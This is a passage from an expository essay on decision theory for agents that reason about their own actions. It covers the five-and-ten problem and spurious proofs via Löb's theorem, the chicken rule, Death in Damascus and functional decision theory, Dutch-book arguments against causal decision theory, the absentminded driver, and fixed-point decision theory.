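    if Agent outputs 10, return 10
    if Agent outputs 5, return 5

Agent:
    search for a long time for proofs of sentences like
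        "output 5 leads to x, and output 10 leads to y"
        (x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10)
    if some proof has x greater than y, return 5
    otherwise, return 10
```

Each program can refer to the other's code, and the agent can refer to its own. There is an argument that the agent will prove this sentence, P: "If the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing." One would instead expect the search to find no proof with x greater than y, so that the agent takes the $10 by default. The argument goes as follows.

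1. Suppose P is provable. If the agent searches for long enough, it finds a proof.
2. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent then takes the $5.
3. The universe returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not take the $10. In logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false, so the second half of P is true as well.

Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. This reasoning uses only the code of the two programs, so the agent's proof system can carry it out too. The last step is Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It states that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. With □X standing for "X is provable", that is

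□(□P → P) → □P

So P is provable, and the agent finds the proof and takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The proof is valid, but its conclusion about the $10 is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10. More thinking won't correct the mistake, because the agent's own choice makes P true.

### Where the problem came from

Vladimir Slepnev designed the first agents of this kind. *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (Slepnev, 2010) describes a program that looks for proofs, up to some maximum length, of what each action would be worth, and takes the action with the highest value it has found. He wanted to show that a deterministic program with perfect knowledge of itself could still consider alternatives.

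Most of the sentences this program proves have false premises, since it will take only one action. Slepnev argued that this was safe. If the program could derive a contradiction from the premise that it takes some action, it could also prove that the action had an enormous payoff. It would then take the action, making the premise true. But this protects the program only if it searches far enough to find the proof of the enormous payoff. If it stops at the first proof for each action, it may find only a proof that the action is bad.

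Benja Fallenstein was the first to point out that spurious proofs were a problem. Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, then constructed an example. (UDT is updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to do whatever would have seemed wisest in advance.) In his example, a separate program gives the agent a proof that some action is best, and the agent checks the proof before acting on it. By Löb's theorem, the separate program can find a valid proof that the agent should take an action worth 5 when it could have taken one worth 10.

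Slepnev warned that a designer could create this problem by accident. If the calculation that leads to the 10 is long and complicated, a legitimate proof about it will be long too. The spurious proof doesn't need to include that calculation, so it stays short, and an agent that tries short proofs first may find the spurious one first.

Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, worked out which designs are vulnerable. An agent that takes an action once it has proved that the action achieves a fixed goal is safe, because it needs a proof only about the action it actually takes. The problem arises when an agent compares actions. Even an agent that gives up a fallback option only for something provably better can prove that the fallback is bad, and make this true by abandoning it. Demski and Garrabrant's agent has this structure, with the $10 as its fallback.

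### Can the agent prove the crucial step?

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a post on LessWrong, disputes the step from "P is provable" to "the agent takes the $5". Even if a proof of P exists, the agent may first find a proof that favours taking the $10, and stop there. To rule this out, the agent would have to prove that no provable statement has a shorter disproof, which it can't do. The step does work if the agent ignores everything except proofs of P, but then its designer has more or less guaranteed that it will take the $5.

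One commenter replied that the problem isn't about any particular program. When an agent that takes the $10 considers taking the $5, the commenter said, it has to imagine what its own reasoning would have been, and some programs fail at this and others don't. This is a reasonable account of why the problem matters, but it doesn't answer the objection, which was about Löb's theorem.

The objection fails against Demski and Garrabrant's program, in which only a proof with x greater than y affects the choice, and any such proof leads to the $5. But they admit that they "slightly cheated" by making the $10 the default. Benson-Tilsen's *UDT with Known Search Order* (2014) had already given a better answer for agents that treat the two bills alike. Benson-Tilsen agrees that the step doesn't always work. If it did, the agent could use the same reasoning to prove that it takes the $10, which would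 be a contradiction. The step works when the agent knows enough about the order in which it looks for proofs.

Suppose the agent starts by checking whether the $10 is worth 0 and whether the $5 is worth 5, and records the first value it can prove for each. If it were provable that the agent doesn't take the $10, then any claim about what would happen if it did would be provable too. The agent would record 0 for the $10 and 5 for the $5, and take the $5. So if there were a proof that the agent doesn't take the $10, it wouldn't take it. The agent can prove this because it knows its search order. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove that it doesn't take the $10, so it takes the $5.

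Benson-Tilsen proves a general result about such agents, assuming that they can always tell whether a statement is provable. Suppose the possible values are 0, 5 and 10, and ties go to the $10. The result then implies that the agent takes the $5 only if the first value it checks for the $10 is 0 and the first value it checks for the $5 is 5 or 10, and otherwise takes the $10.

LessWrong's wiki entry *5-and-10* (last edited in March 2026) also notes that the danger depends on what a program can deduce about itself. It gives an informal, reversed version of the argument. The agent reasons that it will never take the $5, because the $10 is worth more. "I take the $5" is therefore false, and a false statement implies anything, including that taking the $5 leads to a fortune. So the agent takes the $5. But an agent whose proof system proves only true statements can't take the $5 by this reasoning,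 because doing so would make its first conclusion false.

### The chicken rule

The chicken rule uses this kind of conflict to protect the agent. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, presented an agent that follows the rule, and Benson-Tilsen credits the idea to Vladimir Nesov. The agent has an oracle, an imaginary device that it can use to find out whether any given statement is provable in a formal system S. It then follows three steps:

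1. If S proves that the agent will not take some action, take that action immediately.
2. Otherwise, for each action, find a payoff that S proves the action would lead to. If some action has no provable payoff, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

The first step, which looks reckless, never takes effect if S is sound, meaning that S proves only true statements. If S proved that the agent would not take the $10, the agent would take it, and S would have proved something false.

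This also prevents the spurious proofs. S can prove from the universe's code that taking the $10 leads to a payoff of 10. If S could also prove that taking the $10 leads to a payoff of 0, it could prove that the agent doesn't take the $10, since the payoff can't be both 10 and 0. A sound system can't prove that about this agent, so the agent finds only the correct payoffs and takes the $10. Slepnev's example was Newcomb's problem, where the same reasoning leads the agent to take one box.

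Slepnev and Benson-Tilsen don't mention the weak thesis in these works, but the chicken rule makes something like it true of their agents. The weak thesis is a claim about anyone who deliberates, while the chicken rule is an instruction a programmer adds to keep an agent ignorant of its choice. Without the rule, an agent can be certain what it will do and still follow its usual procedure for choosing, as the agent that takes the $5 does.

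The comparison also bears on Rabinowicz's point that a harmless prediction can survive deliberation. In the five-and-ten problem, certainty does harm because an agent that proves it won't take the $10 can then prove anything about what would happen if it did. A credence of 80 per cent that it won't take the $10 doesn't have this effect. The problem is therefore a good reason to build some agents so that they satisfy the weak thesis, but it doesn't support the strong one.

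Slepnev's agent also resembles a person on the modular reading, who can predict her choice as a believer but not as a chooser. S can't prove which bill the agent will take, but a stronger system that assumes S is sound can prove that it takes the $10. Unlike the diner, though, the agent doesn't need a part that uses the stronger system. If it chose by using that system, it would need a chicken rule for that system too.

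Benson-Tilsen calls the rule unappealing because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. It is unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule, and the rule is hard to adapt to probabilities. The obvious version is to take any action with probability zero, but in one framework this may give such actions only infinitesimal probabilities, which are smaller than any ordinary positive number.

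*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe*, another LessWrong post, describes an agent that always pictures a number just before choosing it. One might prove from scans of the agent's brain that it will picture a 5, without first proving anything about its choice. Taking the $10 would require it to picture a 10, which contradicts that proof, so one could then prove any payoff for taking the $10.

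This doesn't work against Slepnev's agent. If S could prove all this, it could also prove that the agent won't take the $10, and the oracle would detect that. It is more likely to work against an agent with limited time to search, which might prove the false payoff but miss the proof about its choice. The post also criticizes the rule more generally as a "hack" that avoids one contradiction without explaining how an agent should reason about actions it won't take.

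Slepnev and others later reformulated these agents in provability logic, a logic for reasoning about what a formal system can prove, and found that the agents' search order made a separate chicken rule unnecessary. The new agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action that provably leads to the outcome it is considering. If it could prove that it won't take some action, it could prove that the action leads to the best outcome, and would take it. Benson-Tilsen had found much the same for agents that know their search order. The only order that guarantees the best choice, whatever the payoffs, is one that checks the highest possible payoff first for every action.

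### Why uncertainty is not enough

A simpler solution might be to keep the agent always a little uncertain. Even if it knows its code perfectly, it can't be sure that its hardware will work. Demski and Garrabrant give two reasons why this often fails. An agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still make the usual mistake within that 95 per cent. And even if uncertainty gives every conditional probability a value, the values may be unreasonable.

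In their example, an agent almost always takes the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and then it would be insane, which would have many other bad consequences. If the agent goes left because it expects those consequences, its reasoning has gone wrong. It satisfies the weak thesis, because it gives going right a small but nonzero probability, so there is no division by zero. Its expectations may even be accurate, since going right really would be a sign of damage. But it can't learn from them what would happen if it went right with its circuits intact.

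Demski and Garrabrant then consider epsilon-exploration, in which the agent actually takes each action with some small probability. If it faces similar choices often enough, it can learn what each action leads to. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. They suggest that an agent should do something else whenever it is too sure what it will do, which is close to a chicken rule for probabilities.

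But an action can have different results when an agent takes it unpredictably. Suppose an agent that explores in this way applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. The interviewer may be unable to predict a random theft, or may see no point in punishing a one-off theft. The agent could learn from exploring that stealing is beneficial. But if its policy were to steal, the interviewer would see that in the code and have good reason not to hire it.

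### Is the $10 still an option?

Demski and Garrabrant use the five-and-ten problem to show how little we understand about reasoning from "what if I did this?", even when an agent knows everything about its situation and only has to pick the larger sum. People manage this easily. Someone who knows she will take the $10 may have the absurd thought that she would have to be blind to take the $5, but she still takes the $10. A formal agent can take the $5 because of an equally absurd thought about what would happen if it took the $10. Demski and Garrabrant are not predicting, however, that intelligent machines will have trouble because they work out their own actions.

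A commenter on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* offers a less mysterious explanation, that the problem arises only because researchers use the logical "if" instead of the "if" in "what would happen if". This explains the spurious proofs well, but the cosmic ray example still goes wrong even though it uses conditional probabilities rather than the logical "if".

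Levi's premise is that an act is not an option for someone who is certain she won't do it. His argument was not about proof-searching programs, but if we apply the premise to one, taking the $10 stops being an option once the agent has proved that it will take the $5. Taking the $5 is then its only option, so the choice can't be irrational. But the agent still gets $5 when a slightly different program would have got $10, so the premise describes what went wrong but doesn't fix it.

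In a footnote, Rabinowicz gives a less controversial version of the premise, in which an act is not an option if the agent believes both that she won't do it and that she wouldn't do it even if she deliberated about it. This version works better for people, because someone may expect not to do something only because she expects not to think about it. To apply it to the agent in the five-and-ten problem, we would have to know what the agent would do if it considered the $10 properly, which is another question about what would happen if its program behaved differently.

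## Agents that give their own actions probabilities: bets, copies and self-fulfilling predictions

Few agents have proved what they will do, but most are more or less confident about it. According to the strong thesis, an agent has no degree of confidence about its own action while it is deliberating. Several well-known arguments in alignment research concern agents who are unsure what they will do, but only some of these arguments need act credences.

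### Death in Damascus

Rabinowicz uses Death in Damascus to show that act credences affect deliberation. An agent must spend tomorrow in one of two cities, a or b. Death has predicted where she will go and is waiting there, and she dies if they are in the same city. Suppose Death's predictions are right 90 per cent of the time, and her act credence for going to a is p. The probability that Death is in a is then 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), or 0.1 + 0.8p, which gives these chances of survival:

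- in a: 0.9 − 0.8p
- in b: 0.1 + 0.8p

If p is 0.7, she has a 34 per cent chance in a and a 66 per cent chance in b, so b looks better. But as she leans towards b, p falls, and once it is below 0.5 she does better in a. The two cities look equally good only when p is 0.5.

A causal decision theorist reasons in this way because her choice cannot move Death. An evidential decision theorist instead considers her probability of surviving given that she goes to each city, which is 10 per cent for both, whatever p is. The example therefore shows that act credences matter to causal decision theorists, but not that every agent needs them. A causal decision theorist who accepts the strong thesis also cannot keep a probability for Death's location, because Rabinowicz's formula would then commit her to an act credence. If she thinks it 66 per cent likely that Death is in a, for example, that act credence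 is 0.7.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) uses a version in which Death is never wrong, survival is worth $1,000, staying in Damascus is free and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1. If the agent starts 90 per cent confident that she will stay, staying is worth $100 to her and fleeing $899, so she becomes more confident that she will flee. As in Yudkowsky and Soares's version, Joyce's procedure leaves her 50.05 per cent confident of staying, and she may then do either. Levinstein and Soares object that she will sometimes pay $1 to flee to a city where she is sure to die.

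They also hold that she cannot rationally be certain of her choice beforehand, because the opposite choice would then be the rational one under causal decision theory. This is the weak thesis restricted to problems like this one, and it follows from the payoffs rather than from the nature of choice.

Act credences can matter to evidential decision theorists too. Rabinowicz mentions Ellery Eells's argument that someone facing Newcomb's problem learns about her own inclinations as she deliberates, so her choice gradually stops being evidence about what is in the boxes. Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023) models this mathematically. In an earlier model by Brian Skyrms, the agent could get stuck between the two choices while her choice was still evidence about the money. In Huttegger's model, the evidence keeps fading and she becomes certain that she will take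 both boxes. This may fail if she believes the predictor knows something about how she decides that she can't discover by reflection. Huttegger cites Rabinowicz's paper in a note but sets the dispute aside, calling it a "natural assumption" that people can have act credences while they deliberate.

### Choosing the output of a decision procedure

Levinstein and Soares's own answer is functional decision theory. It is one of the logical decision theories, in which an agent chooses as if she were fixing the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. In *New paper* (2017), MIRI presented it as a general-purpose decision theory. The agent draws a diagram of what depends on what, in which the output of her procedure determines both her act and Death's prediction. To evaluate an act, she sets the output to that act and works out what follows:

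U(a) = Σ P(s | do(FDT(P, G) = a)) u(o[a, s])

P stands for her probabilities, G for the diagram, s for a possible state of the world and u(o[a, s]) for the utility of doing a in that state. The "do" means that she sets the output directly instead of treating it as something she has learned. Levinstein and Soares's version of causal decision theory uses the same formula, except that she sets only her act, which doesn't change where Death is.

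If she sets the output to "flee", Death is in Aleppo, and she dies there after paying a dollar. If she sets it to "stay", she dies in Damascus but keeps the dollar, so she stays. Her credence that she will stay makes no difference, because setting the output overrides it.

This is also different from taking the act as evidence. Suppose a homeowner hears a rumour that she has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor who knows whether the rumour is true has sent her a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends it only if she has no termites and will pay, or has termites and won't pay. Paying would therefore be strong evidence that she has no termites, so an evidential decision theorist pays. A functional decision theorist doesn't, because her decision procedure can affect whether the letter arrives but not whether she has termites.

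Functional decision theory can therefore do without act credences, although Levinstein and Soares assume that agents have them. But it requires agents to ask what would happen if a deterministic procedure gave a different output for the same input, which is logically impossible. Levinstein and Soares admit that nobody has a full theory of how to reason about this, or of how similar two procedures must be to count as the same. The theory thus avoids one problem about self-prediction but still has the problem behind the five-and-ten mistake. A philosophy journal rejected Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on the theory, and Schwarz published his referee report on the paper in *On Functional Decision Theory*, explaining why he thinks their account is wrong.

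Not all of Levinstein and Soares's criticisms of causal decision theory depend on act credences. In a case they take from Ahmed, fleeing is free, and the agent can pay $1 to let a coin that Death can't predict choose her city. The coin gives her an even chance of survival, which is worth $499 after the price. But whatever she thinks about Death's location, one of the cities seems to give her at least an even chance for free, so causal decision theory tells her not to buy the coin, and she certainly dies. The argument works for any probability she might give to Death's location, but it requires her to have one, and the strong thesis says she doesn't.

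Their other main case needs no probabilities. The agent can also climb Mount Olympus for $1,001, and if she dies there she gets to talk to the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her. Her payoffs are:

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Go to Aleppo** | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| **Stay in Damascus** | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| **Climb Olympus** | −1 | −1 | 500 |

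Climbing is worse than either alternative wherever Death is, so a causal decision theorist rules it out without considering any probabilities. She then gets 0, because Death has predicted her choice, while an agent who climbs gets 500. Anyone who accepts the strong thesis still has to answer this argument.

### An offer of two boxes

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who profits from the same kind of reasoning. She offers a buyer two boxes at $1 each, and he may buy one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy, and her predictions are right 75 per cent of the time. He should refuse, because any box he buys has only a 25 per cent chance of containing $3, which makes it worth 75 cents on average.

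A causal decision theorist buys a box. The seller must have predicted that he would buy the first box, the second or neither, and in each case at least one box contains money. The buyer's probabilities for money in the two boxes therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one box has a probability of a half or more. That box seems to be worth at least $1.50.

Oesterheld and Conitzer then add an earlier choice. On Monday, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale of the boxes if the buyer pays her 20 cents. He knows that he would otherwise buy a box and expects to lose 25 cents by doing so, so he pays. He has lost 20 cents for certain, when he could have kept it by refusing both offers.

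The strong thesis seems to block the argument about Tuesday. The buyer's choice is evidence about what is in the boxes, so without act credences he has no probabilities for their contents either. But he still has to decide whether to buy. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a buyer who has a range of probabilities for the contents instead of a single one, and judges each option by the least favourable probability in the range. This buyer refuses both boxes. Rabinowicz used the same rule for his bet in which the other party decides who buys and who sells.

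They don't consider Levi's own rule, which Rabinowicz describes in a footnote. Under that rule, an agent keeps only the options that are best on at least one probability in the range, then chooses among them by their worst outcomes. Refusing the boxes is never best, because on every probability at least one box looks like a bargain. If we represent the buyer's lack of probabilities by such a range, as Rabinowicz does, then under Levi's rule he should buy. So giving up act credences isn't enough to keep the buyer from losing money.

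Rabinowicz's point that an offer can change the probability of an act shows that a bet can be a bad way to measure a belief. This is less of a problem for Oesterheld and Conitzer because they aren't measuring a belief. Their buyer loses money on average whatever his credences become when he hears the offer. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite two other works by Rabinowicz but not his 2002 paper, and they don't discuss whether the buyer can have credences about his own acts.

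They do discuss whether the seller could predict the buyer. She needs to predict him only slightly better than chance. If she is right 60 per cent of the time, a prize of $2.20 is enough to tempt him, and she makes 12 cents on average. If he is a deterministic program and she knows his code, she can predict him perfectly. Choosing by tossing a coin that she can't predict would help him, but she could watch for this and empty both boxes if he does it.

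### Demski's Dutch book

A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone will accept one after another, although together they guarantee a loss. Abram Demski, a co-author of *Embedded Agency*, argues in *Dutch-Booking CDT* that a bookmaker can make one against many causal decision theorists. Demski's 2020 revision of the argument applies to any agent who evaluates acts by asking what would happen if she did them, including functional decision theorists. It requires that, for some act she might do, the result she expects when she asks that question differs from the result she expects given that she does the act.

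Suppose the agent's causal estimate for an act A is 10, her evidential estimate is 6, and her act credence for A is 0.2. The bookmaker makes two offers:

1. Just before she chooses, he offers her a bet for 0.60. If she does A, it pays 10 minus whatever A turns out to be worth. If she doesn't, it pays nothing. She expects A to be worth 6 if she does it, so the bet is worth 0.2 × 4 = 0.80 to her, and she buys it.
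2. While she is choosing, he offers to buy the bet back for 0.30. She now uses her causal estimate, which makes A worth 10 and the bet worth nothing. If she does something else, the bet is worth nothing anyway. So she sells.

She has lost 0.30 whatever she does. The bookmaker knew nothing that she didn't, and she learned nothing between the two offers.

The argument depends on an act credence, the probability the diner gives to her own act. The most she would pay for the bet is that credence multiplied by the gap between her estimates, so she won't buy it if the credence is zero. Levi could still accept the first step, because he allowed people to predict choices they have not yet begun to make. Rabinowicz's point about offers is a more serious difficulty because it also applies to future acts. For example, offering the diner a bet on Friday's wine can change what she expects to order then.

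Demski assumes that the bets don't change the probabilities of the acts, and gives two reasons. By the time the agent chooses, she thinks the bet is worth nothing, so it gives her no reason to do A, whereas the diner orders red to win her bet. The bookmaker can also make the bet so small that it won't affect her choice unless two acts are exactly tied. But in Death in Damascus, Joyce's version of causal decision theory leaves the agent with exactly such a tie. Demski concedes that the reply is not completely convincing and that different laws of probability might apply to acts we can influence, but can't say what those laws would be.

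Another objection is that it matters why the agent is unsure. Suppose she always intends to do the best act and does A only by accident. She then sells the bet back when she carries out her intention but still holds it when the accident happens, which is the only case where it pays, so she has no guaranteed loss. Demski replies that causal decision theory would still advise her to sell in both cases, and that a theory of rational choice should give good advice even to agents who don't always follow it. On this reply, the argument is a criticism of the theory's advice and much less of a threat to an actual machine.

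Demski concludes that an agent's two estimates should agree for any act she might really do, not that everyone should adopt evidential decision theory. If the agent knows exactly what she will do, this requirement covers only one act.

### The absentminded driver and copies

In a footnote, Rabinowicz mentions a problem in which an agent seems to need an act credence to choose at all. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein imagined a driver who will pass two identical exits on the way home and won't remember at the second whether he has already passed the first. In the usual version, he gets 0 for leaving at the first exit, 4 for leaving at the second and 1 for missing both.

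When the driver reaches an exit, the value of driving on depends on what he will do if there is another exit ahead. He would have the same beliefs and preferences there, so he would decide in the same way. So if he thinks there is a two-thirds chance that he would drive on at the next exit, he should give the same chance to driving on at this one.

That figure happens to be consistent, because it gives him no reason to change what he is doing. If he drives on two thirds of the time, he reaches the second exit on two thirds of his trips, so any exit he finds himself at has a three-fifths chance of being the first. Leaving is then worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Driving on is worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2 from the first exit and 1 from the second, which with those chances also averages 1.6.

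The driver's case is a better reply to Spohn's claim that act credences are useless than the ones Rabinowicz gives in his main text. Without an act credence, the driver can't calculate the value of driving on, so act credences do more than save him time or explain why he wavers. Levi's distinction between present and future choices doesn't avoid the problem, since the driver can't tell which choice he is making. Rabinowicz claims only that such problems might cause trouble for the strong thesis.

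But the driver needs the prediction only if he chooses for one exit at a time. A functional decision theorist would choose his procedure's output for both exits at once. If he drives on with probability q at each exit, he gets 4q(1 − q) + q², or 4q − 3q², on average. This is highest when q is two thirds, which he can work out without predicting his own choice.

Agents with copies are in a similar position. Levinstein and Soares describe a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins, who reason identically in separate rooms. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A causal decision theorist defects, and doesn't need an act credence to see that this is better. A functional decision theorist cooperates, because she treats the output of her decision procedure as settling both choices. If the better choice depended on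 what her twin did, a causal decision theorist would need to know how likely the twin was to cooperate, and would then have the same probability for her own cooperation.

Alignment researchers have connected the absentminded driver problem to Death in Damascus. The wiki entry *Death in Damascus* recommends the driver problem as a related problem that involves finding a stable policy but doesn't require a perfect predictor.

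### Predictions that make themselves true

In the post *FixDT*, short for "fixed-point decision theory", Demski describes an agent that decides by choosing what to predict. Demski credits the name and many of the ideas to Scott Garrabrant. Demski starts with magic that works only for people who believe in it, like the wall Harry Potter has to walk through to reach his train. Someone who wants to catch the train should believe he can get through.

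An ordinary set of probabilities can't represent this, because what will happen depends on which probabilities the agent adopts. Demski instead gives the agent a function f. For any probabilities P that it might adopt, f(P) is what would then be likely to happen. The agent has to follow two rules:

- **Epistemic:** choose probabilities that would be accurate if adopted, so that f(P) = P. Such a P is a fixed point.
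- **Instrumental:** among the fixed points, choose the one with the highest expected utility.

Some functions have no fixed point, such as the one for Askell's Bob, whose behaviour flips when the prediction reaches 50 per cent. Demski rules out such cases by requiring f to be continuous, so that it can change steeply but can't jump. Some prediction close to 50 per cent is then correct. Demski defends this requirement as a limit on how precisely an agent can know itself. The requirement guarantees that the agent can settle on a prediction, but if Bob's behaviour really does jump, the prediction will still be wrong.

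Demski then suggests that predictions could control all of an agent's actions. Suppose a robot's motor runs if the robot is sufficiently confident that the motor will run, and otherwise stays off. Each of the predictions "the motor will run" and "the motor will stay off" is accurate if the robot adopts it, so the robot adopts the one with better results. It doesn't need a separate step for choosing an action. In Levinstein and Soares's version of Death in Damascus, an agent built like this could be sure of dying in Damascus, or sure of dying in Aleppo a dollar poorer. It would choose Damascus, as a functional decision theorist would.

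This is nearly the opposite of the strong thesis. Spohn argued that act credences play no part in choosing, but this robot acts by settling on one. Joyce also thinks that an agent's beliefs about her decisions are self-fulfilling, but in his theory she still compares acts by their expected results. The robot can finish with an act credence of 1, which is compatible with the weak thesis only if its deliberation is over by then.

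Demski doubts that such an agent could learn what it controls. The agent sees what happens after the prediction it makes, but not what would have happened after a different one. Suppose there are two fixed points, one good and one bad, and the agent gives a lot of weight to a false hypothesis that moves every prediction halfway towards the bad one. It will settle on the bad prediction, which will come true. The false hypothesis is correct about what follows that prediction, so the agent never finds evidence against it. This resembles the five-and-ten problem, in which the agent's false belief about the $10 survives because it never takes the $10. But here the agent doesn't need to prove anything or be certain in advance.

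The agent may be able to learn some fixed points. If a 60 per cent prediction makes the motor run 70 per cent of the time, experience will push the agent's predictions up towards certainty. But if the motor responds the opposite way, experience will push them back towards 50 per cent, and the agent won't learn to turn the motor fully on or off. Demski presents these as reasons for pessimism, not as proof that the approach fails.

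One remedy is to bias the predictions towards good outcomes. Demski imagines a news network whose forecasts of bank runs help cause them. Each week there are about 5 per cent more runs than the network forecast, so honest reporters keep raising their forecasts. The network could tell reporters to lower each forecast by 10 per cent, but the forecasts would no longer be honest probabilities, and viewers might learn to add the 10 per cent back.

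Another option is to build the bias into the motor, so that it shifts the robot's predictions towards better results before acting on them. The robot could then learn the predictions it wants to make. But the motor would have to work out which results were better, and Demski points out that the motor might as well make the whole decision, which would be ordinary decision theory again.
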